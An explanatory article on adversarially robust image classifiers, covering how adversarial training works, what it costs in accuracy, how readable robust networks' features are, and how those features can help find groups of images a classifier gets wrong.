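# Using the features of adversarially robust models to diagnose image classifier errors

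## What are robust models, and why use them to study errors?

An adversarially robust model is a neural network whose output changes fairly little when someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Engineers built these networks for security, but by 2019 researchers had noticed that the internal features of a robust image classifier are often things a person can picture and name, such as stripes or a patch of water. That made robust networks also useful for working out what kinds of images a classifier gets wrong.

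### How an image classifier is built

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and gives out a label. Most have two parts. A long stack of layers boils the pixels down to a much shorter list of numbers, and a single linear layer turns that list into one score per label. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, call the short list the representation of an image $x$, written $R(x)$, and define it as the activations of the penultimate layer. The score for label $i$ is then

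$$s_i(x) = \sum_j w_{ij} R_j(x) + b_i$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects neuron $j$ to label $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. The label with the highest score wins. Each $R_j(x)$, the activation of one penultimate neuron, is a neural feature. Because the score is a plain sum, anyone can read off how much each neural feature added to a given label or took away from it. The layers further down offer no such easy accounting.

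Most research on this subject uses ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 whose penultimate layer has 2,048 neurons. It is usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, some broad ("desk", "plate") and some very narrow ("ruffed grouse"). People labelled the training images by hand. The yearly contest built on them had become the standard test of large-scale object recognition by 2014, when its organisers wrote *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each class has about 1,300 training images and 50 validation images for checking the result.

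### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Someone who knows an ordinarily trained image classifier can change its answer by altering a photo so slightly that it looks the same to people. The altered photo is called an adversarial example. Engstrom and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 labelled 76.13% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.13% after they altered each image in this way.

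The attack changes the image in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes how the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, would change with each pixel value. The attacker then adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds a fixed limit. This method is called projected gradient descent, although the attack uses it to increase the loss.

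Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small over images $x$ and their labels $y$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \mathcal{L}_\theta(x, y) \right]$$

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that any permitted change $\delta$ can produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right]$$

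The double bars stand for the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. The limit $\varepsilon$ caps that length. Most of the robust networks in this line of work use a limit of 3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 3 spread evenly over them moves each one by about 0.008, or two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and nobody would notice. A change of the same length could instead turn three black pixels white.

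Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network this large, so training approximates it. Engstrom and colleagues took seven attack steps on each batch of images and then updated the weights using the attacked versions. Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so this method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

Another common norm, $\ell_\infty$, limits the change in each pixel value separately, usually to 4/255. Public leaderboards for ImageNet mostly use it. The two limits permit different sets of changes, so an accuracy figure for one kind of robust network does not apply to the other.

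### What robustness costs

Robust networks do worse than standard ones on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 30 robust ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard, all of the $\ell_\infty$ kind, with standard versions of the same architectures. The robust models average 73.12% on unaltered images, 8.52 points below their counterparts. Only one beat its counterpart, by 0.39 points. The most robust model classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly and 62.12% of attacked ones. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the figures have not changed recently. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because Bunzel took many of the standard accuracies from original training recipes rather than later, better ones.

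The $\ell_2$ network that matters for error analysis loses much more accuracy. This network, the robust ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues, scores 57.90% on unaltered images, over 18 points below the standard network, and 35.16% under attack. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained the same architecture with the same size limit and got 62.83% on unaltered images, so the exact size of the loss depends on the training run. Accuracy in their other networks falls as the limit grows, from 75.80% with standard training to 70.43% at a limit of 1 and 56.13% at a limit of 5.

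*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes two common explanations for the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness conflict for some data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the loss to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well on ordinary images but that a small adversarial change can reverse. A standard network can use these patterns freely, but adversarial training penalizes relying on them, so a robust network loses the accuracy they would have added. The two explanations are compatible, since data full of non-robust features are one way for accuracy and robustness to conflict.

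A robust network that mislabels about four in ten ImageNet photos is a poor classifier, so the reason to use it in error analysis must be something other than its accuracy.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a hypothetical classifier gets 90% of the 1,300 training images in a class right. Its 130 errors might be spread evenly, or 100 of them might fall among 200 photos with a green background. In the second case, the classifier would fail on half of those photos and on fewer than 3% of the rest. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a user whose photos mostly have green backgrounds.

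A failure mode is a describable group of images on which a classifier errs unusually often. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), Sahil Singla, Besmira Nushi and their co-authors argue that aggregate test scores do not reveal important patterns of failure. In *Salient Imagenet* (2021), Singla and Feizi retell the well-known case of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photos stood in green pasture, so the network came to associate pasture with cows and failed on cows standing on sandy beaches. A test set with the same pastures would not have revealed the problem. Singla and Feizi also mention skin-lesion detectors that depend on irrelevant visual artefacts, where a hidden failure could do a patient real harm.

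To find the beach cows, someone has to know which photos show a beach, but ImageNet's labels only name an object. An analyst can split errors in a spreadsheet by any column or search text for words, but photographs don't come with attributes to sort by. The usual remedy has been to have people list suspect attributes and then pay crowd workers to mark each one, image by image.

Labelling attributes by hand is expensive. Singla and Feizi paid workers ten cents a task and collected five answers to each. At that rate, marking a single attribute across all of ImageNet's training images would cost around $650,000. A yes-or-no question could cost less than their tasks did, but there are many attributes to ask about. Singla and Feizi's method is designed to reduce human labelling, yet the cost still limited them to 232 of the 1,000 classes.

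The other difficulty, which more money would not solve, is that people label only the properties they suspect of causing errors. Singla and Feizi point out that if a network relies on a property nobody thought of, the labelling can miss a critical failure mode.

### Core and spurious attributes

Analysts want to know whether an attribute is present and how it relates to the object. Singla and Feizi call an attribute core for a class if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it. Fingers are spurious for "band aid". The same attribute can be spurious for one class and core for another, as a flower is for "bee" and "daisy", respectively.

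They chose this wording after an earlier one failed. In their first trials, they told crowd workers that an attribute was spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog with its legs out of the frame is still a dog. When the question is whether the attribute is part of the object, limbs count as core attributes.

Singla and Feizi also give a formal version. Let $L$ be the label, $C$ the core attributes and $S$ the spurious ones. Then

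$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C)$$

so that once the core attributes are known, the spurious ones add no information about the label. They call even this incomplete, because it ignores other confounding factors.

The definitions of core and spurious attributes don't refer to any particular network. Calling water spurious for "albatross" is a judgement about albatrosses, and it takes an experiment to find out whether a given classifier relies on the water. Errors can come from missing core attributes as well as from spurious ones. For example, a classifier may fail when a crop cuts off the part of an object that it depends on.

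### Borrowing attributes from a robust model

The central idea is to let a robust network supply the attributes. An analyst runs a set of images through two networks. The robust network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called neural features, and the classifier under study gives each image a label that is either right or wrong. The analyst then searches for neural features whose high or low values are associated with wrong labels, and people look at the few that turn up and name them, for example "buckle" or "green background". Singla, Nushi and their co-authors built a search of this kind, called Barlow. Nobody has to guess the attributes beforehand or annotate thousands of photos, and the robust network's weak accuracy matters less because its labels aren't used when another classifier is under study.

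This method works only if people can tell what a neural feature responds to. Engstrom and colleagues gave the main early evidence that they can. They found that altering an image to increase one neuron's activation in a robust network tends to produce a recognisable pattern, and that they could rebuild a rough likeness of a whole image from the network's 2,048 feature values for it.

Robust networks can classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each given confident but conflicting labels by two robust ImageNet classifiers, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. On images designed to make a classifier disagree with one of the others, each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about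 chance. The majority vote of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The experiment deliberately sought the worst cases, and the four classifiers were $\ell_\infty$ networks. But 17 other robust models, not used to make the images, still agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another. These results don't rule out nameable features in robust networks, because a network can combine such features into labels in ways no person would. But the evidence for nameable features has to come from examining the features themselves, not from assuming that robust networks see as people do.

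To help diagnose errors, neural features must be related to those errors as well as easy to interpret. A neuron might respond only to dog collars, for example, yet have no connection with any mistake. This concern is greatest when the model under study is a standard network, which has its own neurons and possibly none that responds to collars. If it fails more often when the robust network's "dog collar" feature is high, that pattern primarily describes the photos and tells a user which ones to be wary of. It is harder to establish whether the collar contributes to the failures, because photos with collars also differ from photos without them in other ways. More of them may be close-ups, for instance, or taken indoors.

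## What do a robust model's features look like?

Engstrom and colleagues started from a fault in standard networks. They took two unrelated photos, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and searched for a change $\delta$ to the first that would give it nearly the same representation as the second:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert R(x_2) - R(x_1 + \delta) \rVert_2$$

The search works much like the attack in adversarial training, except that it reduces the distance between two images' feature values instead of increasing the loss. On a standard network, it easily finds an altered image, $x_1' = x_1 + \delta$, that has almost the same feature values as $x_2$ but still looks like $x_1$ to a person.

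Suppose $x_1$ shows a dog and $x_2$ a bird. If one neuron responded only to beaks and another only to feathers, any image with the bird's feature values would have to show something like a beak and feathers. The altered dog photo $x_1'$ has those values but shows neither. A high value in a standard network therefore doesn't guarantee that the image shows anything in particular. A neuron may still be a decent guide on ordinary photos, since images like $x_1'$ don't arise by accident.

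### Rebuilding an image from its feature values

On a robust network, by contrast, the same search produces an image that looks like $x_2$, though it is not an exact copy, whether the search starts from another photo or from random noise. Engstrom and colleagues also reconstructed recognisable versions of structured random patterns and of objects from classes that were not in the training data, so the features evidently contain more information than the network needs to assign its own labels.

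The search used no regulariser (an extra term or trick that steers it towards natural-looking images). It could also change the pixels by any amount, because its formal limit was a distance of 1,000 and two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels can never be more than 388 apart.

Most of the published pictures come from an easier task than full ImageNet, sorting images into nine broad groups such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The robust network for that task labels 92.39% of unaltered images correctly, far more than the 1,000-class network that matters for error analysis. Engstrom and colleagues also rebuilt images using full ImageNet and describe the results as nearly identical.

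The experiment also measured how close the search could get to the target's representation, as a fraction of that representation's length, when the length of the pixel change was capped. A small change was enough to get close with a standard network, but with a robust network the search could not get close until the cap was far above the limit of 3 used in training. Some resistance to small changes is expected, since that is roughly what adversarial training is designed to produce, but here it extended well beyond the changes the network had trained on.

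The curve alone doesn't show that the features mean anything to people, because a network whose features barely changed for any input would resist the search just as well. The pictures provide the remaining evidence. In them, as the robust features get closer to the target's, the image also looks more like the target. Parts of the target appear even under a tight cap, when the search is still far from matching the target's representation.

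### Turning up one neuron

Error analysis needs individual features, so the more relevant test takes one neuron $j$ and changes a starting image $x_0$ to make that neuron's activation as high as possible:

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta} R_j(x_0 + \delta)$$

This is the simplest form of feature visualisation. On a standard network, it easily raises the activation, but the resulting image is little help because it often still resembles the starting image or fills with unrecognisable abstract patterns.

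Researchers usually deal with this by adding a regulariser, for instance by randomly shifting and rotating the image during the search. This improves the pictures but makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network and how much from the regulariser. Even with a regulariser, the penultimate layer remains hard to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues cite the designers of a popular visualisation method, who found no particularly meaningful ideas behind the neurons in that layer of GoogLeNet, a standard network.

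In the robust network, the bare search produced recognisable patterns. A given neuron produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images, including noise. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern in the test photos that activated the neuron most strongly. This comparison with real photos is important for naming features, but they illustrated it with only two neurons, showing three high-activation and three low-activation photos for each. They chose those neurons at random, which makes it less likely that they picked flattering cases. Still, they didn't count how many of the 2,048 neurons have a pattern that people can name, or ask anyone outside the project to name the patterns.

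Their third demonstration adds a feature to a chosen photo. The search is the same, but it stops as soon as the chosen neuron's activation exceeds that of every other neuron in the layer, to preserve the original scene. Raising one neuron's activation adds stripes to whatever is in the photo, and raising another's adds red limbs. The evidence is again a set of pictures, which show how raising a neuron's activation changes an image. That is not quite the same as showing what activates the neuron in ordinary photos.

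### Saliency maps and a small replication

The first signs of this came a year earlier, from maps of whole classifiers rather than single neurons. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) computed how strongly each pixel affects the loss and displayed the result as an image, a simple kind of saliency map. The maps looked like noise for standard networks, but for robust networks they followed the edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond clipping extreme values and rescaling.

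Tsipras and colleagues also made adversarial examples with a far larger perturbation limit than they used in training (40 instead of 1 on their simplified ImageNet). Attacks on a standard network produced a noisy version of the original photo, while attacks on a robust one tended to produce an image that looked like the wrong class, so a person might well give it the same label as the network. The researchers called these experiments "only exploratory". A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), presented similar maps for a ResNet-50 and noted that testing agreement with human vision would require human subjects and a rigorous definition of such agreement.

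*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares each network's gradient map with the direction in which a small change would make the image more typical of the training data. It scores their alignment with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how similar two images look. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, alignment improved with robustness up to an intermediate level, then got worse. Very robust networks trained on ImageNet photos shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels lost both accuracy and alignment. More robustness is evidently not always better, although no person judged these maps.

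Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, repeated several of the tests on a small scale. He trained a standard and a robust network under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, and another pair on 150 ImageNet classes. To check the rebuilt images, he ran them and the originals through a separate network, Inception V3, and measured the distance between their feature values. For two sets of images from the 150 classes, the distances were 12.84 and 14.91 with the robust network and 23.3 and 26.75 with the standard one.

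He also generated images that raise the score of a whole class and compared 9,000 of them with real photos using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard statistic on which lower is better. The distance was 81.2 for the robust network's images, 237.53 for the standard network's, and 7.62 for a set of real photos. By this measure, the robust network's images are much closer to real photos than the standard network's, but still far from matching them.

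For single neurons, Boychev gives only pictures, and a recognisable picture doesn't establish what a neuron detects. For example, maximising one neuron's activation produced a texture typical of starfish, and the test photos that activated it most were all of starfish. The neuron could detect that texture or starfish in general, and these photos are consistent with both.

Boychev's saliency maps, made with two more elaborate methods, are also smoother for the robust networks and concentrate on distinctive parts of the object. For one padlock photo that the robust network mislabelled, the map highlighted the background, and he attributes the error to this. That is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require testing the network on the same padlock against another background.

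### Tests with people

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognize images rebuilt from a network's activations. They started from noise, as Engstrom and colleagues sometimes had, and adjusted it to match a natural image's activations at various depths in the network. Participants then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. With standard networks, people did little better than chance on images matched at the deepest layers, although the networks classified those images as easily as the originals.

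Adversarial training made the images more recognisable in all five vision networks that Feather and colleagues first tested. They also trained networks on random changes of the same size, which gave no such benefit. When they added a smoothness regulariser to the search on a standard network, people recognised more of the images, but still fewer than those from an adversarially trained network.

People still recognised deep-layer images from every robust network less well than natural photos. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that withstood attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable images (a correlation of 0.31, $p = 0.099$). This is compatible with the rise and fall that *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* reports, because a curve that goes up and then down can leave little overall correlation. Someone choosing a network as a source of attributes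 therefore can't rely on its robustness score to predict how readable its features will be.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, asked how much images can vary while a network still treats them as equivalent. Starting from a photo, they searched for a new image that kept the network's score for the photo's class, say "cup", high while differing as much as possible from the photo in either its pixels, a middle layer of the network or a deep layer. Differences in the pixels mostly appeared as changes in brightness and contrast, those in the middle layer as changes in texture and colour, and those in the deep layer as changes in viewpoint or the number of objects.

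Their robust network was the ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3. Twenty-five people saw each image for a twentieth of a second and chose among 12 categories. They recognised images from the robust network much more often than images from a standard ResNet-50, but the advantage shrank with depth. The robust network's images were easiest to recognise when the difference was in the pixels and hardest when it was in the deep layer, while the standard network's images were easiest when it was in the deep layer. Simple maximisation had not revealed this pattern, since people classified images that maximised the robust network's class scores about as accurately as natural photos.

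The images were also shown to other networks. Results from robust networks of every architecture closely matched the human pattern, but those from only some standard networks did. For a few standard networks, the gap between the two sources of images was narrower. In a separate test without people, Tausani and colleagues generated images from an $\ell_\infty$ network. These were again more recognisable on average than the standard network's images, but less so when standard networks classified them. Agreement among robust networks is weak evidence of human-like features, because networks trained in the same way may share the same quirks.

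This study provides limited evidence about neural features for two reasons. Its scores are for whole classes, and each score combines all 2,048 features. Its search also used an image generator trained on natural images, so even the standard network's pictures were less noisy than they would have been without the generator.

### Can an optimised image mislead?

Anyone who names a neuron from the image that maximises it assumes that the neuron processes photos the same way it processes that image. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that this assumption is unsafe. They prove that for any unit in a neural network, there could be another with the same maximising and minimising images that behaves quite differently in between. Without further knowledge, an observer predicting the unit's response to another image can't do better in the worst case than guess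 the midpoint between its lowest and highest values.

They also built networks that exploit this gap. In Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), they inserted a detector that distinguishes photos from optimised images and switches each unit between two behaviours accordingly. A unit could then respond normally to photos while its maximising image showed the Mona Lisa. Rigging every unit in the last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a standard ResNet-50, a different trick made the maximising images of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

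The test on an unaltered network is more worrying, because few people who diagnose a classifier's errors will be facing a saboteur. Geirhos and colleagues made optimised images for ten classes in Inception-V1 and ran them through the network alongside photos of the same classes. If an optimised "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it ought to activate roughly the same units as cat photos do. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for optimised images were hardly more similar to those for photos of the same class than the activations for photos of an unrelated class were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Photos from two other collections, one consisting entirely of objects outside ImageNet's classes, didn't show the same drop in similarity, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain it.

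There is some reason to expect robust networks to do better. The proofs make an exception for functions that change slowly enough as the input changes. For these functions, an observer can at least use the maximising image to judge whether a new image's value is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. The outputs of robust networks tend to change more slowly, but adversarial training only covers changes to an image that are small compared with the distance between photographs. Two photos whose pixel values differ by 0.1 on average are at least 38 apart, and a network's output can be steady over a distance of 3 and still change a great deal over 38.

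Geirhos and colleagues' sabotage also worked on a robust network, the $\ell_\infty$ ResNet-50 of Salman, Ilyas and colleagues. The detector distinguished photos from optimised images 99.19% of the time. The other trick again made the optimised images for a whole layer nearly identical, and lowered accuracy by 0.14 points. They had to adjust this second trick because photos and optimised images activated the robust network's units to more similar degrees, and for some units a photo produced a slightly higher activation than the optimised image. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who uses optimised images to identify features. But they ran their comparison of photos with optimised images only on the standard Inception-V1, so it remains unclear what it would show for an unmanipulated robust network, including the $\ell_2$ network used for error analysis.

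The objection also has limits, which its proponents acknowledge. The proofs concern the worst case and don't establish how common it is among real neurons. In earlier experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people shown a unit's optimised images did better than chance at picking which of two photos activated it strongly. They did better still when shown strongly activating photos instead. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and pairing the images with real photos, as Engstrom and colleagues had done for the robust neurons they illustrated.

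Even with real photos, it can be unclear which attribute a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass in a network whose training photos always show cows on grass. The unit's optimised image might well be a realistic cow in a field, which would pass their check. An observer would name the unit "cow" and miss the spurious attribute, unless they also looked at how the unit responds to grass without a cow.

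## Why are robust features easier to see?

Feature visualisation, which produced the pictures of stripes and red limbs, changes an image along the gradient, the direction that raises a neuron's activation fastest. In a standard network, that direction is usually a faint pattern that people can't make out. Adversarial training seems to stop most such patterns from raising the activation, so raising it takes a change people can see. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this, which are not fully consistent with each other.

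### Robustness as a prior

Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to impose a prior, an assumption about what a network should learn that its designers build in beforehand. Designers had already done this with convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. In adversarial training, they do it by choosing which changes to a picture shouldn't alter the network's answer. If people can't see any of those changes, a network that keeps its answer under all of them is as insensitive to them as people are, and Engstrom and colleagues expect this to push it towards the features people use. Tsipras and colleagues had made much the same argument a year earlier.

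However, a model that ignores the same small changes as people doesn't necessarily notice the same things. The prior covers only changes far smaller than the difference between two photos, so robust models can still disagree with people, as Reznik and colleagues found. They also describe earlier work by Golan and colleagues, who generated small images that two networks labelled differently. People tended to agree with a robust network over a standard one, but when both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images.

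### Robust and non-robust features

A fuller explanation has to cover what the network can still use once it ignores these changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature very broadly, as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

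$$\mathbb{E}\left[ y \cdot f(x) \right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x + \delta) \right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it.

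To show that such features exist in real photos, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. For each image, they picked a target class and changed the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class. The changes had an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the nine-group version of ImageNet. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a person would see an ordinary cat labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

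| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-group ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed target per original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, the alterations may have slightly strengthened visible features of the target class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh that got a small amount of accuracy from this effect. The fixed version's result is harder to explain this way. If every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", a network that learned from the visible content would label the cats in the test set "deer" too. A score of 43.7% means the network learned a good deal from patterns that people couldn't see, and that those patterns also occur in ordinary photos.

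Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features by rebuilding each CIFAR-10 training image from a robust network's feature values. Like Engstrom and colleagues, they started each reconstruction from another randomly chosen image. A new network, trained on the rebuilt images without any attacks, correctly labelled 85.40% of unaltered test images and 48.20% under attack with a limit of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.25% and 4.49%. When they rebuilt the images from a standard network's values instead, accuracy under attack was 0.82%. Much of the robustness therefore came from the content of the training images.

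These results suggest why visualisation fails on a standard network. Suppose a neuron responds to fur and also to a faint pattern that tends to appear with fur. Gradient ascent will raise the neuron's activation mainly by adding the faint pattern, because this takes smaller changes in pixel values than adding fur, so the picture will hardly change. If a neuron in a robust network can't depend much on the faint pattern, gradient ascent has to add something like fur.

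This argument has a gap, because adversarial training limits how much the label scores can go wrong but doesn't directly limit any single neuron. Several neurons could vary a lot under a small change to the image, as long as their effects on the scores cancelled out. The matching experiment of Engstrom and colleagues suggests that this doesn't usually happen, since small changes to a photo couldn't bring a robust network's feature values close to those of another photo.

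Researchers still disagree about how much non-robust features explain adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, citing ones that Preetum Nakkiran built without any generally useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the usefulness of non-robust features more broadly. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

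The proposal that robust and non-robust features overlap matters more for error analysis. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a standard network could depend on whiskers even though its feature visualisations never show them.

### How the size limit changes a linear classifier

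A small example shows how adversarial training shifts a classifier from faint patterns to visible ones. Suppose that two classes of image differ in only two ways. Along a bold direction, such as a broad patch of stripes, the class centres lie at +5 and −5, and the standard deviation within each class is 1. Along a faint direction, such as a barely visible texture, the centres lie at +0.5 and −0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.1. Each centre is five standard deviations from zero along either direction, so the stripes or the texture alone would separate the classes almost perfectly, with about one error in 3.5 million images.

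An attacker can change an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 3. A classifier that uses only the stripes has a margin (the distance from a class centre to the boundary) of 5, and the attack can reduce it to 5 − 3 = 2. A classifier that uses only the texture has a margin of 0.5, which the attack can reduce to 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the attacker can push a typical image well over the boundary.

Most classifiers combine many directions. For any linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the attacker wants the permitted change that lowers the correct class's score most. The score is linear, so the attacker should use the whole limit in the single most damaging direction:

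$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\left( w \cdot (x + \delta) + b \right) = y\left( w \cdot x + b \right) - \varepsilon \max_{\|u\| \le 1} w \cdot u = y\left( w \cdot x + b \right) - \varepsilon \|w\|_*$$

The worst-case margin is the ordinary margin minus the limit times $\|w\|_*$, the dual norm of the weights. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (2021) uses Hölder's inequality to derive the corresponding formula for the loss. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the most damaging change points in the opposite direction to $w$, and the dual norm is also the $\ell_2$ norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change every value by the full amount, and the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute weights.

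In the example, the best standard classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 5 for the stripes and 50 for the texture. With the weights scaled to length 1, the margin at a class centre is just under 1, and an attack of size 3 lowers it to about −2. The gradient of a linear score is $w$, so following it to make an image more typical of a class mostly adds texture that nobody can see.

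Adversarial training favours different weights. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) notes that the most robust linear classifier under an $\ell_2$ limit is the one with the widest margin. If we ignore the spread within each class, its weights for the stripes and the texture are in the ratio 5 to 0.5, and its worst-case margin is about 5.02 − 3 = 2.02. The texture's weight has fallen from ten times that of the stripes to a tenth of it. Using the stripes alone would be nearly as good, but the texture keeps a small weight because this adds almost nothing to the $\ell_2$ length of the weight vector.

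Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, by contrast, an attack reduces the margin in proportion to the size of each weight, even a tiny one. If the attacker can move the stripes and the texture by 1 each, the worst-case margin with positive weights is $4w_{\text{stripes}} - 0.5w_{\text{texture}}$, so the best weight for the texture is exactly zero. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proves a result of this kind for a linear classifier with many non-robust features.

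Tsipras and colleagues use an $\ell_\infty$ example to show how vulnerable this can make a classifier. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. A standard classifier combines the weak features and is right more than 99% of the time, but an attack that shifts each one slightly can reverse their combined effect and reduce accuracy to below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses the single reliable feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

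Ilyas and colleagues analyse the $\ell_2$ case for two bell-shaped classes, with the spread included. They find that robust training acts as if the data varied more than they do, replacing the true covariance $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the size limit grows. The formula holds for limits below some threshold and for a slightly relaxed version of the problem. Setting $\lambda = 1$ for illustration, the variances of the stripes and the texture become about 2.62 and 1.10, and their weights about 1.91 and 0.45. The standard classifier's gradient was 79 degrees away from the line joining the two class centres. The new one is 8 degrees away, so following it changes the image in roughly the way that one class differs from the other.

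### Small gradients and sparse gradients

Over a short enough distance, a deep network's scores change almost linearly, with the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ in place of $w$. A small attack can therefore shift a score by about $\varepsilon \|\nabla f(x)\|_*$, so adversarial training should favour networks for which this shift is small. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

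Their training objective adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One measures how far an attacker can move the scores of the training examples in the wrong direction, and the other is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. They then let the number of examples and neurons grow without bound while both penalties and the attack limit shrink to zero at matching rates. In that limit, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier that makes the ordinary loss as small as possible and, among all such classifiers, minimises

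$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_* \, d\mu(x) + \alpha [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The integral is the average dual norm of the gradient over the data distribution $\mu$. The term $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$, called the Barron semi-norm, measures the complexity of $f$ by how large the weights must be to represent it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. When several classifiers do equally well on the data, training therefore picks one that is simple and has small gradients.

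Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, and penalising it favours sparse gradients, with most entries at or near zero. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have $\ell_2$ length 1, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 1.42, so the penalty is smaller when the whole gradient is in one pixel value. A saliency map made from a sparse gradient has a few bright areas on a dark background.

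Lunk and colleagues checked this on larger networks, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the $\ell_\infty$ ResNet-50s that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues had trained on ImageNet. Networks trained with larger perturbation limits had sparser gradients, although very few entries were exactly zero. They also trained a two-layer network to tell frogs from ships. On a sparsity scale from 0 to 1, its gradients scored about 0.12 after standard training and 0.20 after adversarial training.

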